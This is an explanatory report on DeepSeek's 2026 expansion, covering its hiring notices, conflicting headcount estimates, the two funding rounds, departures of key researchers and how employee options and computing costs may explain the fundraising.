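# DeepSeek's hiring and growth plans in 2026

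## What did the report of 27 October 2026 say, and what is DeepSeek?

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company with offices in Beijing and Hangzhou. It develops large language models, which read and write text and computer code. It publishes the models for anyone to run and also sells access to them at low prices. Liang Wenfeng founded the company in 2023, and his investment fund financed it until 2026, when DeepSeek raised money from outside investors in two rounds. The first raised about 51 billion yuan in June. The second ended in the autumn at about 105.5 billion yuan, the largest round yet for a Chinese AI company.

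On 27 October 2026, when the second round was nearly finished, the Chinese outlet Ifeng Tech published a short news item by Dong Yuqing about DeepSeek's team and its founder's living arrangements. *知情人士：DeepSeek大举扩充团队，梁文锋长期在北京租房住* (2026) contains two new claims about the business: DeepSeek's staff was growing quickly, and the company was laying out a new growth path for investors.

### Who made the claims

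The evidence for the fast growth is better than the evidence for the growth path. Several people familiar with the matter told Ifeng Tech that DeepSeek had recently been expanding with great force. Only one person, whom Dong describes as close to DeepSeek, mentioned the growth path, saying that it included a large expansion of the team. That person could be an employee or an investor. An investor would have heard the company's pitch directly, but would also gain from a story of growth. The Chinese verb means "to plan" rather than "to present", so it is also unclear whether DeepSeek had a finished plan to show or was still working one out.

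The same person said that Liang has long rented a home in Beijing and keeps it plainly furnished, the personal detail used in the headline. This person also said that the company's main places of work are Beijing and Hangzhou. On the day the item appeared, the Hurun rich list ranked Liang, aged 41, seventh in China with 280 billion yuan, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (Guo, 2026).

The item's other four paragraphs collect information that was already public: the press reports on the funding round, a June notice in which DeepSeek promised to at least double every department, a September call for about 150 recruits, and some product news. The product news includes a ranking by OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to models from many companies. DeepSeek's models had topped its weekly usage table for three weeks running.

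Many English-language readers will have seen the story in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026), a two-paragraph summary. TechNode credited both claims to "several people familiar with the matter", which makes the growth path look better sourced than it is. TechNode published at 14:00 Beijing time and Ifeng Tech last revised its item at 14:26, so the summary must rest on an earlier version, which may have read differently. That could explain the attribution, but TechNode more probably merged two sentences into one.

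Neither outlet gave a headcount before or after the expansion, a hiring target beyond the two earlier notices, or a date by which the company wanted the new people. The only detail they gave about the growth path is that it includes more staff. Dong did not report which products, customers or countries the growth should come from, or what it should cost.

Other evidence supports at least the direction of the claim about hiring. DeepSeek made the June promise in a notice, which AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek plans to at least double staff in all departments* (2026) reported the next day. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers* (2026) reported that the September openings came from a manager, Cui Tianyi. These notices show what DeepSeek wanted, but not how many people had joined by late October.

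There is less evidence for the growth path. Yicai's *消息称DeepSeek拟在最新一轮融资中筹得约1000亿元人民币* (2026) carried a 22 October report by the Shanghai Securities News that DeepSeek would spend the new money on model training, computing power and recruitment. The newspaper had checked with several sources close to the company and its investors. So investors probably knew they were paying for a larger staff. It is less clear whether they had seen an actual plan, since those who took part in the round could get little material about DeepSeek, according to Yang Xiaoxiao's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026).

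### DeepSeek's silence, and the state of the funding round

Ifeng Tech printed no statement from DeepSeek and did not mention asking for one. *DeepSeek 完成史上最大规模融资* (Song, 2026) noted that the business site Huxiu sent the company questions about the funding round on 22 October and had received no answer by publication. Four weeks later, when the new investors were already in the company register, DeepSeek had still not commented on the amount or the details, according to *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (Liu, 2026).

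This is how the company usually behaves. Kong (2026) observed in *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑* that from April, when news of its fundraising first came out, until late October, its official WeChat account posted only about models, open-source releases and technical reports. Because the company so rarely answers questions about its business, its silence about a story is not evidence that the story is true or false.

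Ifeng Tech wrote on 27 October that DeepSeek was about to complete the funding round, and that the exact sum and the list of investors had not yet been disclosed. Some of its competitors had been less careful, calling the round complete on 22October after Bloomberg reported that day that DeepSeek had raised about 100 billion yuan. Dongcha Beating's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026), for example, treated the round as formally closed. But Reuters reported the same day that the deal would close in the coming days and that its terms could still change. China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) included both accounts. Song's headline announced completion, but the text described what would follow "if" the deal went through.

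Part of the disagreement is over what "complete" means. A funding round can count as complete when investors commit, when they pay, or when the company register lists them as owners, and these steps can be weeks apart. Later reports favour the cautious reading, that the round was still being negotiated. Guo recounted that the final figure of 105.5 billion yuan, about 5 billion more than in the earlier October stories, reached the press on 30 October. TMTPost's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地* reports that the register changed on 17 November. Dong's source was therefore describing a company in the last days of a negotiation, when it had an obvious reason to talk to investors about growth. But it had little need to persuade them, because demand for shares had already pushed the target up twice, from 50 billion yuan to 80 billion and then to about 100 billion.

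### DeepSeek before the expansion

DeepSeek is registered in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province in eastern China. Its main operating company dates from July 2023, according to register data in DoNews' *DeepSeek增资至约1992万*. Liang already ran High-Flyer, a quantitative fund, which trades on signals from mathematical models rather than the judgement of human stock-pickers. High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's research and computing, and DeepSeek took no outside money in its first three years. In 2024 Liang told an interviewer that the company had no short-term plans to raise any, according to Dongcha Beating.

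In a 2024 interview, when few people outside the industry had heard of DeepSeek, Liang also explained why the company gives its models away. Kong quotes Liang as saying that DeepSeek would not close them because a strong technical ecosystem matters more than a closed business model.

DeepSeek became widely known in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. R1 competed with the models of much richer American companies at a fraction of their cost. Share prices fell around the world, wiping out about $1 trillion of market value, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Yang Liang (2026) in *消息称 DeepSeek 最新一轮融资筹集近千亿元*. Investors feared that companies selling chips and data centres were worth less if good models needed less computing power than they had assumed.

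DeepSeek released V4, its next major generation, in April 2026. The V4 technical report lists nearly 300 authors, which gives a rough sense of the size of the research effort, though not of the whole company. In September DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, a cheaper and more efficient successor, and this time shares in two Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Zhipu, fell. Yang Liang reports that people in the industry pass around a chart from the testing firm Artificial Analysis showing what they call the "DeepSeek death zone". A company is in the zone if its models are neither better nor cheaper than DeepSeek's.

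By October 2026, DeepSeek had a large effect on its industry but little money by American standards. OpenAI and Anthropic had each raised more than $100 billion, while DeepSeek's second round raised about $15 billion.

### How DeepSeek's business works

DeepSeek's models are *open-weight*, meaning that the company publishes their trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them. Parameters are the numbers, set during training, that determine what a model writes. Once DeepSeek has published them, it has less control over what people do with them. The published models also don't include the safety filters that run on DeepSeek's own servers, as Liu (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. DeepSeek doesn't earn a fee when people run a published model on their own machines.

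China Daily reports that most of DeepSeek's revenue comes from its *API*, the paid interface through which developers send requests to a model that DeepSeek runs for them. According to Kong, DeepSeek had never sold a subscription to ordinary consumers. It charges for the API by the *token*, a unit of text that is roughly a short word or part of one. In October, DeepSeek said that just one of its computing clusters handled 155 trillion tokens a day.

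Running a trained model to answer requests is called *inference*. A company pays a large sum to train a model before releasing it, but it also pays for inference on every request, so it has to make inference efficient if it wants to charge little. To do this, DeepSeek designed V4.1 Flash to use only 8 billion of its 552 billion parameters while reading a request and 16 billion while writing the reply. According to the company's figures in Song, the model's working record of the text it has already processed takes up a quarter of the fast memory and an eighth of the disk storage that the previous generation needed. On 20 October DeepSeek also published DeepInfer, the software that spreads its inference work over thousands of chips.

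These savings matter most for *agents*, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. An agent may read a set of files, change one, run a test, read the error message and try again. At each step it has to take account of everything that came before, so a single task can use many times as many tokens as a chatbot conversation. The software that gives the model tools, memory and a place to work is called its *harness*. DeepSeek has a product called DeepSeek Harness and a team of the same name, led by Cui Tianyi, who advertised the 150 openings in September.

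### Timeline, April to December 2026

Some of the dates are uncertain. Dongcha Beating says the first funding round closed on 16 June, while Kong says it closed at the end of the month. The evidence that DeepSeek is preparing for a stock-market listing comes from press reports, including Bao's *报道：DeepSeek完成1000亿元融资 宁德时代和腾讯参投*. The latest product releases are better documented because DeepSeek announced them itself. Anue's *#DeepSeek 新聞* lists them by day.

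| Date (2026) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April | DeepSeek opens its first outside funding round; late in the month it publishes the V4 technical report | Press for the round, company for V4 (Kong; Dongcha Beating) |
| June | The first round closes at about 51 billion yuan | Press; exact day disputed |
| 25 June | DeepSeek announces that it will at least double every department | Company notice (AsiaOne) |
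| Mid-July | The second round begins | Press (Liu) |
| Late August | DeepSeek starts talking to banks about a listing on the STAR Market, Shanghai's board for technology companies | Press (Bao) |
| 7 September | Cui Tianyi advertises about 150 engineering jobs | Public post by a manager (Yicai Global) |
| September | DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash; late in the month Yan Wentao, a former venture investor, joins as chief financial officer | Company for the model (Song), press for the appointment (Bao) |
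| 17–20 October | DeepSeek updates V4.1 Flash and publishes DeepInfer | Company (Kong) |
| 22 October | Bloomberg reports that DeepSeek has raised about 100 billion yuan; Reuters expects the deal to close within days | Press, unnamed sources (China Daily) |
| 27 October | Ifeng Tech reports fast hiring and a new growth path | Press, unnamed sources (Ifeng Tech) |
| 30 October | The final figure for the second round, 105.5 billion yuan, appears | Press (Guo) |
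| 17 November | The second-round investors' holding partnership enters the company register as a shareholder | Registry filing (TMTPost) |
| 1 December | DeepSeek publishes the DeepInfer code that it uses on Huawei's Ascend chips | Company (Anue) |
| 3 December | DeepSeek publishes a summary of its policy on severe AI risks | Company document (Liu) |

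## Whom is DeepSeek hiring, and how large could it become?

DeepSeek's 2026 hiring drive began with a few scattered openings for people who could build agents. In March the company advertised for agent software engineers, researchers to work on agents' learning algorithms, and engineers to plan agents' training data, according to Jiang Fan's *DeepSeek成立以来规模最大扩招，意味着什么？* (2026). Cui Tianyi joined that month to lead the new Harness team. Cui had co-founded a quantitative trading firm in Hong Kong and, like Liang, studied at Zhejiang University.

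The new team struggled to find people. Liu Xiaojie (2026) reports in *DeepSeek计划所有部门扩招一倍，还开放了一个特别岗位* that it was already recruiting in May, and on 21 June Cui wrote on social media that it was still very short of staff. Cui described interviewing candidates every day and putting up small advertisements everywhere. The team wanted researchers, engineers and product managers, full-time or as interns, in Hangzhou or Beijing.

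DeepSeek's recruitment poster asked for good communication skills in Chinese, and some readers took this to mean that the company would not hire foreigners. Cui replied that DeepSeek needs people who can work in Chinese, just as American companies need people who can work in English. That is reasonable, but the requirement still excludes most engineers at DeepSeek's American competitors.

### The June notice

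DeepSeek began to advertise in its own name on the evening of 25 June, four days after Cui's post, with a notice on its official WeChat account and website. The notice's title means roughly "Looking for you who shine". DeepSeek wrote that it was trying to "at least double the size of every department", as translated in *DeepSeek on hiring spree* (Xu, 2026). Jiang describes the notice as the largest public recruitment drive in the company's history.

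DeepSeek listed 33 kinds of post, each of which could have one vacancy or twenty. ChinaTechNews' *China's DeepSeek whose low-cost AI model shocked tech industry plans to double its workforce* (2026), which is based on a Wall Street Journal report, gives 27 kinds of post. The Chinese reports and the South China Morning Post, for which Xu writes, all give 33, so the figure of 27 probably comes from grouping similar posts differently.

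The posts fall into seven groups, which Yicai Global lists in English:

- full-stack development and algorithms, the largest group, with eight kinds of post, including server-side engineers, engineers for the data from which a model first learns, AI search specialists and the Harness team
- core AI systems research and development, which covers computing clusters, file storage, and the software for training models and running them
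- operations and maintenance, for people who keep the clusters fast and reliable
- product development, with product managers and staff to look after users' experience and service
- model data strategy
- deep learning research
- corporate functions, such as human resources and legal work

Some of this work was new to DeepSeek, or at least to its job advertisements. The model data group wanted managers for specialist subjects such as medicine, law and less widely taught languages, and others for creative work and emotional intelligence. Managers like these decide what a model should learn in their field and what counts as a good answer. A computer can often check a program by running it, but there is no test that simple for a legal opinion or a diagnosis, so DeepSeek needs people who know the subject.

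Liu Xiaojie thinks these posts show that DeepSeek expects rival models to become more alike, and so wants to compete on specialised products. Jiang thinks the company wants to build up data that competitors lack. Both explanations are plausible, but neither reporter quotes DeepSeek on its reasons.

The data-centre team wanted people to plan, design and run facilities. Most of the jobs in the notice were in Beijing or Hangzhou, but for these posts DeepSeek's website also listed Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia where a large data centre for its models is being built. TechNode describes the Ulanqab jobs as construction roles. The hiring suggests that DeepSeek does not rely entirely on rented computing power.

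DeepSeek also advertised for "Frontier" researchers to study continual learning (a model's ability to keep learning from experience after training), models that improve themselves, and new approaches to building AI. Jiang points out that this is long-term research, unlike the work in most of the engineering posts.

The oddest opening was for "cross-boundary AI talent". DeepSeek asked for people with extraordinary abilities who wanted to help build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Xu defines as AI that reaches or exceeds human capabilities. Applicants could come from any professional background, and DeepSeek promised to match them with a research or engineering team that suited their interests. It would look favourably on people who had taken an unusual path, excelled in one field or started a business.

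In the same notice, DeepSeek said it had "never sought geniuses". The two statements are hard to reconcile, but the rest of the notice suggests that the company cared less than usual about formal credentials. Every post was open to interns, and DeepSeek said new recruits would work on its most important tasks from the start, as AsiaOne also reported.

### The 150 engineers of September

In September, DeepSeek sought more experienced people for a narrower range of jobs. On 7 September, Cui advertised about 150 jobs on X, mainly for engineers with two to ten years in the industry. Mengchen (2026) noted in *DeepSeek一口气扩招150人！0个AI研究岗* that none was in AI research. The only job titles were server-side development engineer and agent elastic computing engineer.

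Server-side engineers write programs that run on a company's own machines rather than on a user's phone or laptop. DeepSeek wanted them to work on its research platform, agent components, tools for its own developers, the API, online services and data engineering.

The elastic computing engineers would work on DSec (DeepSeek Elastic Compute), a platform the company first described in its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). To train an agent, the model has to attempt a huge number of tasks, usually in closed-off computing environments where it can run programs without damaging anything else. "Elastic" means the supply of these environments can grow and shrink with demand.

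According to Mengchen, DSec has a gateway that receives requests, a program on each machine that carries them out, and a monitor that watches the whole cluster. It runs on 3FS, DeepSeek's system for storing files across many machines. DeepSeek now wants to rework every layer, from the operating system and virtual machines to the network, storage and the software that assigns work. It warned applicants that nobody had done much of this before, so they would have no existing solutions to copy. Some new engineers would develop the platform and talk to its users. Others would work on the lower layers, where DeepSeek would favour applicants who had pushed part of an operating system to the limits of the hardware.

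Although the call included no research posts, many of the new engineers would work for the researchers. Only two of the six server-side areas directly serve outside users. Engineers on the research platform would watch how researchers work, find out what slows them down and build tools that shorten the time between idea and test. Others would automate software releases and moving data between clusters, and try out agents that diagnose faults.

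DeepSeek also seems to have been looking for researchers through other channels. Baijing Lab's *DeepSeek今年将扩招到1000人* (2026) reports that the company had prioritized recruiting for post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems after it has learned from a mass of text. Baijing Lab, which doesn't name its source, says Liang used to think post-training was a job for big companies and had put too little into it. Cui had also approached several small start-up teams for advice on agents.

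### Why so many engineers?

Cui said that anything in computing becomes much more complex at a much larger scale. DeepSeek's data was growing fast, and so were its numbers of machines, training runs, tests, agent environments, users and requests. The existing systems might not cope with future demand, so the company needed engineers to maintain, upgrade and in some cases rewrite them. Cui called the need for staff unprecedented.

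Cui was trying to attract applicants, so had a reason to make the job sound big. But DeepSeek does have a lot of users for such a small company. Yicai Global reports that the research firm QuestMobile counted 129 million monthly users in June, making DeepSeek the third most used AI application in China, after ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen.

Liang had reportedly given investors a rather different picture in a four-hour meeting. *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), a collection of his remarks published by elsewhere, quotes him as saying that a few people were enough to maintain the API, that DeepSeek didn't even have customer service, and that it needed no sales staff because users would come by themselves. The publication cautions that some of the wording may differ slightly from his.

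The September call partly fits this, since it included no sales jobs. But DeepSeek also sought API engineers who could handle a very large-scale service, and in June it had advertised for user experience and service staff. Either Liang was exaggerating to make a point about priorities, or the company's needs had changed within a few months.

Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told Tao (2026), in *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications*, that competition in the AI industry was moving from training models to building systems. On this view, the leading models now perform about equally well on most tasks, so customers care more about speed, reliability and cost. That fits the API and online-service jobs. It fits the DSec jobs less well, because DeepSeek told applicants for those that their work would determine how efficiently it could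 train agent models. DeepSeek is therefore hiring engineers partly to train better models.

### How many people work at DeepSeek?

DeepSeek promised to double the size of its departments but didn't say how large they were. Liang put the team at 160 people in early 2025, and in September 2026 Yicai Global noted that the company had disclosed nothing more recent. Tao gives about 150 for the same period, but describes this as the core team behind R1.

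Reports of DeepSeek's headcount in 2026 conflict. In June a person close to DeepSeek told Jiang that the company had never had more than 200 people, over half of them working on algorithms. Tao, citing the Chinese outlet Jiemian, puts the total at more than 300 by the time V4 came out in April. These figures cannot both cover the whole staff. In September Mengchen put the headcount at 300 to 500, without giving a source.

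A figure of 300 also appears in notes by someone who visited DeepSeek's Hangzhou headquarters and met its heads of data and infrastructure. The writer later deleted the notes, according to Hacker News user swyx, who reposted them. The notes are undated, but the visit must have taken place after R1 came out in January 2025.

The closest thing to an official headcount for 2026 is the V4 report's list of nearly 300 contributors. Ten of them are former employees, according to KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures*. The list can also include interns and short-term helpers, and it can omit employees who didn't work on the model, such as accountants and recruiters. DeepSeek could therefore have fewer or more employees than the list has names.

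The person who spoke to Jiang may have counted only permanent staff, or only researchers and engineers. In that case DeepSeek could have had about 200 people in its core team and about 300 altogether. This is a guess, but it would explain most of the disagreement. About 300 people in the spring of 2026 seems the best estimate, but the evidence for it may be weaker than it looks, because Jiemian and Mengchen could both have based their figures on the V4 list. If so, their figures would add no further evidence.

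### Double, or a thousand?

Baijing Lab cited an unnamed investor at a leading investment firm who said that DeepSeek wanted to reach 1,000 people in 2026, a much more ambitious goal than the one in the June notice. The investor is the only source for the claim, and Baijing Lab does not say whether the firm owned shares in DeepSeek.

How far the target goes beyond the official promise depends on the starting point:

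| Staff before the expansion | Where the figure comes from | Staff after doubling | Growth needed to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Upper limit given by a person close to DeepSeek, June 2026 (Jiang) | 400 | 5 times |
| 300 | Jiemian's figure for the time of V4's release (Tao) | 600 | 3.3 times |
| 500 | Top of an unsourced range, September 2026 (Mengchen) | 1,000 | 2 times |

Doubling would give DeepSeek 400 people if it started with 200, or 600 if it started with 300. In either case, a company of 1,000 would be much larger than the one it announced plans for. The two goals match only if it already had about 500 people, which is the least well supported of the three figures. They do not strictly contradict each other, because DeepSeek promised to "at least" double and set no upper limit.

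Reaching 1,000 people by the end of the year would also have required very fast hiring. DeepSeek had 300 people in late June, so it would have had to add 700 in about 27 weeks, or 26 a week, and replace everyone who left. The 150 jobs advertised in September would cover only about a fifth of those 700 hires. Perhaps the investor was repeating a longer-term ambition, or a figure that includes interns. A total of 400 to 600 by December would have been easier to reach, and still a big increase from 160 in early 2025.

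The advertisements can't settle the question, because the June and September openings overlap. Wallstreetcn's *DeepSeek发布招聘广告* (2026) shows that the June notice already included server-side and agent-infrastructure engineers. The September jobs were similar, so some of the 150 openings may have been vacancies left over from June.

The September jobs would also change the mix of staff. Suppose DeepSeek had 200 people, a little over 100 of them working on algorithms. If it hired 150 engineers and nobody else, the share working on algorithms would fall from just over half to about 30 per cent. The actual fall would probably be smaller, since the company was also recruiting researchers.

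### Compared with Zhipu and Moonshot

With 1,000 people, DeepSeek would be about as large as its Chinese competitor Zhipu. According to Baijing Lab, Zhipu reported 883 employees in its 2025 prospectus, and an outside estimate for 2026 was around 1,000. The 883 figure is more reliable than any of those for DeepSeek, because a company that sells shares to the public has to disclose details of its workforce.

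Unlike DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, did not grow even after its Kimi K3 model became a great success. Baijing Lab puts its staff at only about 300, roughly the best estimate for DeepSeek before its expansion. So a Chinese company can still produce a leading model with a few hundred people, and DeepSeek didn't have to expand to stay competitive. But DeepSeek has broader plans, since it wants to build its own data centre, agent software and training infrastructure at the same time.

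### Jobs advertised and jobs filled

Public sources up to late October 2026 show DeepSeek's job openings but not how many it filled. Dong reported fast expansion, which suggests that many recruits had arrived. A few senior recruits are known by name, including Cui and the finance chief, Yan Wentao. The sources do not show how many of the 150 engineers had started work, or how many people had left since the ten departures marked in the V4 report.

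## Why did DeepSeek end three years without outside money?

In a July 2024 interview with Lily Yu for the Chinese business publication Waves, Liang said DeepSeek had no short-term plans to raise funds because "money has never been the problem for us." He said the problem was the bans on selling advanced chips to China. He added that more investment does not mean more innovation, because if it did, the big firms would already have a monopoly on it.

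Liang kept to this position after R1 made DeepSeek famous. In March 2025 he was still turning investors away and was reluctant to take money that might change DeepSeek's practice of giving its models away, as Nover reported in *DeepSeek says no to outside investment*. In April 2026, The Information's *China’s DeepSeek is Raising Money for First Time, At $10 Billion-Plus Valuation* reported that the company was looking for investors. DeepSeek did not publicly explain the change, so the likely reasons have to come from press reports and a leaked transcript of Liang's meeting with investors.

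The 2024 interview contains a hint. Yu asked what would protect DeepSeek from competitors if it gave its inventions away. Liang answered that the company's value lay in its team, whose members built up know-how and a culture capable of innovation. Because DeepSeek publishes its models and methods, it has few other advantages that rivals cannot copy, and a rival that hires its researchers gains some of that know-how.

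### The researchers who left

Rivals had been doing this since the second half of 2025, according to Huxiu's *500亿，梁文锋“不学”任正非了* (2026), an article from the magazine China Entrepreneur. It names five people who left:

| Researcher | Work at DeepSeek | Next employer |
|---|---|---|
| Luo Fuli | Helped to develop the V2 model | Xiaomi, to lead its MiMo models |
| Guo Daya | Proposed GRPO, the learning algorithm behind R1 | ByteDance's Seed team |
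| Wang Bingxuan | Core author of DeepSeek's first language model | Tencent's Hunyuan team |
| Ruan Chong | Led work on models that handle images as well as text | DeepRoute, a self-driving company |
| Wei Haoran | Core researcher on reading text in images | Not given |

GRPO has a model attempt the same problem several times, then rewards the attempts that beat the group's average. Guo, who devised it, reportedly went to ByteDance for close to 100 million yuan ($14 million) a year, according to Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek’s Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale*. Huxiu reports that big companies offered core researchers total packages worth tens of millions of yuan each, and sometimes more than 100 million.

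Luo's move probably did not cause the change of policy. Rumours that Xiaomi's founder was courting Luo date from late 2024, and Liang kept refusing investors for more than a year afterwards. The timing of the later departures fits better. Dongcha Beating reports that Guo left in March 2026, and Wang's move to Tencent was confirmed at the end of April. News of the fundraising came out between those two events. Dongcha Beating also cites a CNBC report that DeepSeek decided to raise money after losing core staff.

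Liang seems to have told investors much the same. In a transcript published by the financial site Gelonghui, which neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed, he calls a stable team the company's greatest and perhaps only interest, and the only one on which it cannot compromise. He says DeepSeek is certain to build AGI as long as nobody leaves, and that setbacks would only delay it. He thinks the new funding round has greatly reduced the risk of losing people because employees received a lot of options.

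At the same meeting, though, Liang said that DeepSeek had always lost fewer people than its rivals. The V4 report is consistent with this, since the ten former employees it lists are only about 3 per cent of its contributors, but Liang gave no figures for other companies. Even if he was right, losing a few people can do serious damage when one of them invented R1's learning algorithm. Liang's warning is more believable than his reassurance, because he had an obvious reason to reassure investors about turnover and little reason to exaggerate the danger.

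### How a funding round helps to keep staff

An option gives an employee the right to buy a share later at a set price. If the set price is 20 yuan and the share is later worth 100 yuan, the option is worth 80 yuan. But no outsider had bought shares in DeepSeek until 2026, so employees could not tell whether a share was worth 100 yuan or 10.

Offers from rivals were much easier to value. ByteDance could pay cash, and although it is also private, investors actively trade its shares, as Jiqizhixin's *DeepSeek首次融资落地* (2026) points out. To match such an offer with options, DeepSeek had to show what those options were worth.

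A funding round provides this information because the company and its investors must agree on a value for the whole business. Dividing that value by the number of shares gives a price per share, which employees can use to value their options. Investors have actually paid this price, but it is only a guide for employees, since investors may get rights that employees do not have.

DeepSeek's original plan seems to have had little purpose beyond pricing employees' options. In early April it wanted just $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion, mainly to set that price, according to Crossing River's *DeepSeek's Reported US$7–10 Billion Funding Round*. GMT Eight's *DeepSeek’s $10 Billion Valuation Financing Rumor And Four Layers Of Logical Judgment* (2026) likewise describes the plan as a sale of about 3 per cent of the company that would price the options and leave Liang in almost total control.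 The small sum supports this reading. It was about 2 billion yuan, less than half of what High-Flyer reportedly earned in a year, so Liang could probably have found the money without selling shares.

The low initial valuation is harder to explain. In Dongcha Beating's view, Liang wanted a price high enough to keep his staff, but $10 billion was not very high for such a well-known company. GMT Eight suggests that the valuation was deliberately low, to help Liang choose among investors. Competition among investors then raised it to about 350 billion yuan ($52 billion) by June.

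DeepSeek also set up a new option pool of 5 per cent, which means it reserved new shares for employees. Dongcha Beating works out what the pool was worth at the first-round price:

5% × 350 billion yuan = 17.5 billion yuan

Adding the 17.5 billion yuan pool to the 350 billion gives 367.5 billion yuan, the pre-money valuation that some reports use. This implies that the 5 per cent refers to the shares that existed before the pool. The pool is about 4.8 per cent of the enlarged total (17.5 ÷ 367.5).

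The valuation made a great difference to individual employees. A 0.01 per cent stake in DeepSeek would have meant options on shares worth about 6.8 million yuan at the early April valuation, and 35 million yuan at the one agreed in June. If DeepSeek divided the whole pool equally among 300 people, each would get about 58 million yuan, comparable to the packages rivals reportedly offered core researchers.

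DeepSeek is unlikely to divide the option pool equally. Liang told investors that if the most important and longest-serving employees stayed, few others would leave, even with fewer options and lower pay, because they had not joined only for the money. The company may also need part of the pool for the hundreds of people it wants to hire.

The 17.5 billion yuan is the value of the shares, and employees still have to pay a set price to buy them. The reports do not include that price. If it is close to zero, the options are worth nearly the full amount. If it is the first-round price, their only value at first was the chance that the shares would rise. The second round valued the company at 500 billion yuan before the new money, which would raise the value of the shares in the pool to roughly 21 billion yuan, assuming DeepSeek issued no other shares between the rounds. Employees would then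 have gained about 21 billion yuan if the set price is close to zero, or about 3.5 billion if it is the first-round price.

Employees cannot turn even valuable options into cash until DeepSeek lists on a stock exchange, buys the shares back or allows private sales. According to press reports, a listing is not expected before 2027. The options could lose much of their value in the meantime. A salary from ByteDance carries no such risk, so options work best on people who already believe in DeepSeek. Options may also stop retaining employees once they can sell, since someone who has just become rich has less reason to stay.

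The round gave Liang another way to protect the team. One of his conditions was that investors not poach DeepSeek's employees or finance competing companies those employees start, Tech Buzz China reports. Tencent had just hired Wang, but it then became the largest outside investor in the first round, so it should now be less of a poaching threat. ByteDance and Alibaba did not invest in either round and made no such promise.

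### Could High-Flyer have kept paying?

Many reports also attribute the change to the rising cost of computing. High-Flyer could easily afford DeepSeek in its early days. According to Huxiu, the fund reportedly managed more than 70 billion yuan and made about 5 billion a year in profit, and it put around 3 billion into the first phase of DeepSeek's research. DeepSeek could also use the Nvidia chips High-Flyer had bought before the company existed.

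By 2026 DeepSeek had started to build its own data centres, and Dongcha Beating doubts that High-Flyer could have paid for them alone. Huxiu says a single training run for V4 reportedly cost more than $500 million because DeepSeek had to move its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. That would be about 3.4 billion yuan, or two-thirds of High-Flyer's annual profit.

The $500 million figure is probably too high for one run. Liang told investors that DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, and that most of it had arrived in the previous month or two. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost about $350 million a year, so a $500 million run would have used all of them for about 17 months. The figure may include new equipment, failed attempts or rewriting the software.

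Liang told the investors that money was certainly not the problem, much as he had told Yu two years earlier, and that DeepSeek could not find enough chips to buy. He said he would be delighted to spend the whole first round within six months but thought it impossible, and that spending even 20 billion yuan in 2026 would be an excellent result for the purchasing department. Liang reportedly put 20 billion yuan of his own money into the first round, so he could have covered that year's purchases without outside money.

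Liang was less confident about the longer term. He said DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones, even if it spent all 50 billion yuan. He wanted to train larger models gradually, as more chips became available. So DeepSeek did not need outside money to pay its bills in 2026, but it would need a great deal to match the size of American companies' models.

This could explain why the first round became so large. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* notes that people were still talking about $300 million in April, and the final sum was about 25 times that. Perhaps Liang initially wanted a share price and then saw that he could also pay for several years of computing. Or he may have accepted more money simply because investors offered it.

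The loss of staff is the better-supported explanation for the first round. It is based on Liang's reported words and the CNBC report, and it fits the small size of the original plan. The argument that DeepSeek had outgrown High-Flyer is based mostly on journalists' own reasoning about costs, and Liang's remarks partly contradict it.

The second round is different because its reported uses included computing power. The Shanghai Securities News also quoted an industry analyst who expected spending on computing to rise sharply, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). The analyst believed that DeepSeek was already training models with more than 2 trillion parameters, and that most leading Chinese models would have 5 to 8 trillion within a year. High-Flyer could not have paid for DeepSeek's reported plan to install 160,000 Huawei chips, which would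 cost at least 40 billion yuan at September prices, or eight years of High-Flyer's profits.

### Anthropic's new model and falling share prices

Competition from abroad may have added to the pressure. Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising*, trace the first round to alarm at DeepSeek over Anthropic's Mythos model. The leaked transcript partly supports this. An investor asked Liang how DeepSeek should divide its researchers between long-term questions and catching up with the best coding agents. The transcript garbles the names of the models, but Liang seems to have called matching Anthropic's Opus a fairly certain goal and matching Mythos only a goal. He also said DeepSeek was still well behind a large model that a competitor had not released.

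If Mythos did prompt the fundraising, it was probably by making DeepSeek's need to pay for computing more urgent. Liang planned to respond to the gap by training a larger model, perhaps from the end of 2026, and he needed more chips to do that.

DeepSeek may also have sought more money than it immediately needed in its second round, in case AI share prices fell and investors became less generous. Shares in its competitor Zhipu peaked at 2,980 Hong Kong dollars on 22 June and closed at 484.8 on 20 October, down 84 per cent, according to Dongcha Beating. Over roughly the same months, DeepSeek raised its target from at least 10 billion yuan to about 100 billion, while its valuation rose only from 480 billion to 500 billion, so Liang apparently cared more about the amount raised than the valuation.

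The idea that DeepSeek raised money as a precaution against a crash rests on little more than timing. A company that needed to buy a lot of chips would have done the same. Not every technology share was falling, and the memory-chip maker CXMT rose by 466 per cent on its first day of trading in Shanghai, on 27 July. DeepSeek also did not act as if it were hurrying to raise money before a crash. In late July it told investors that it was pausing the round after remarks attributed to Liang spread online, as Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. Talks resumed more quietly in early August.

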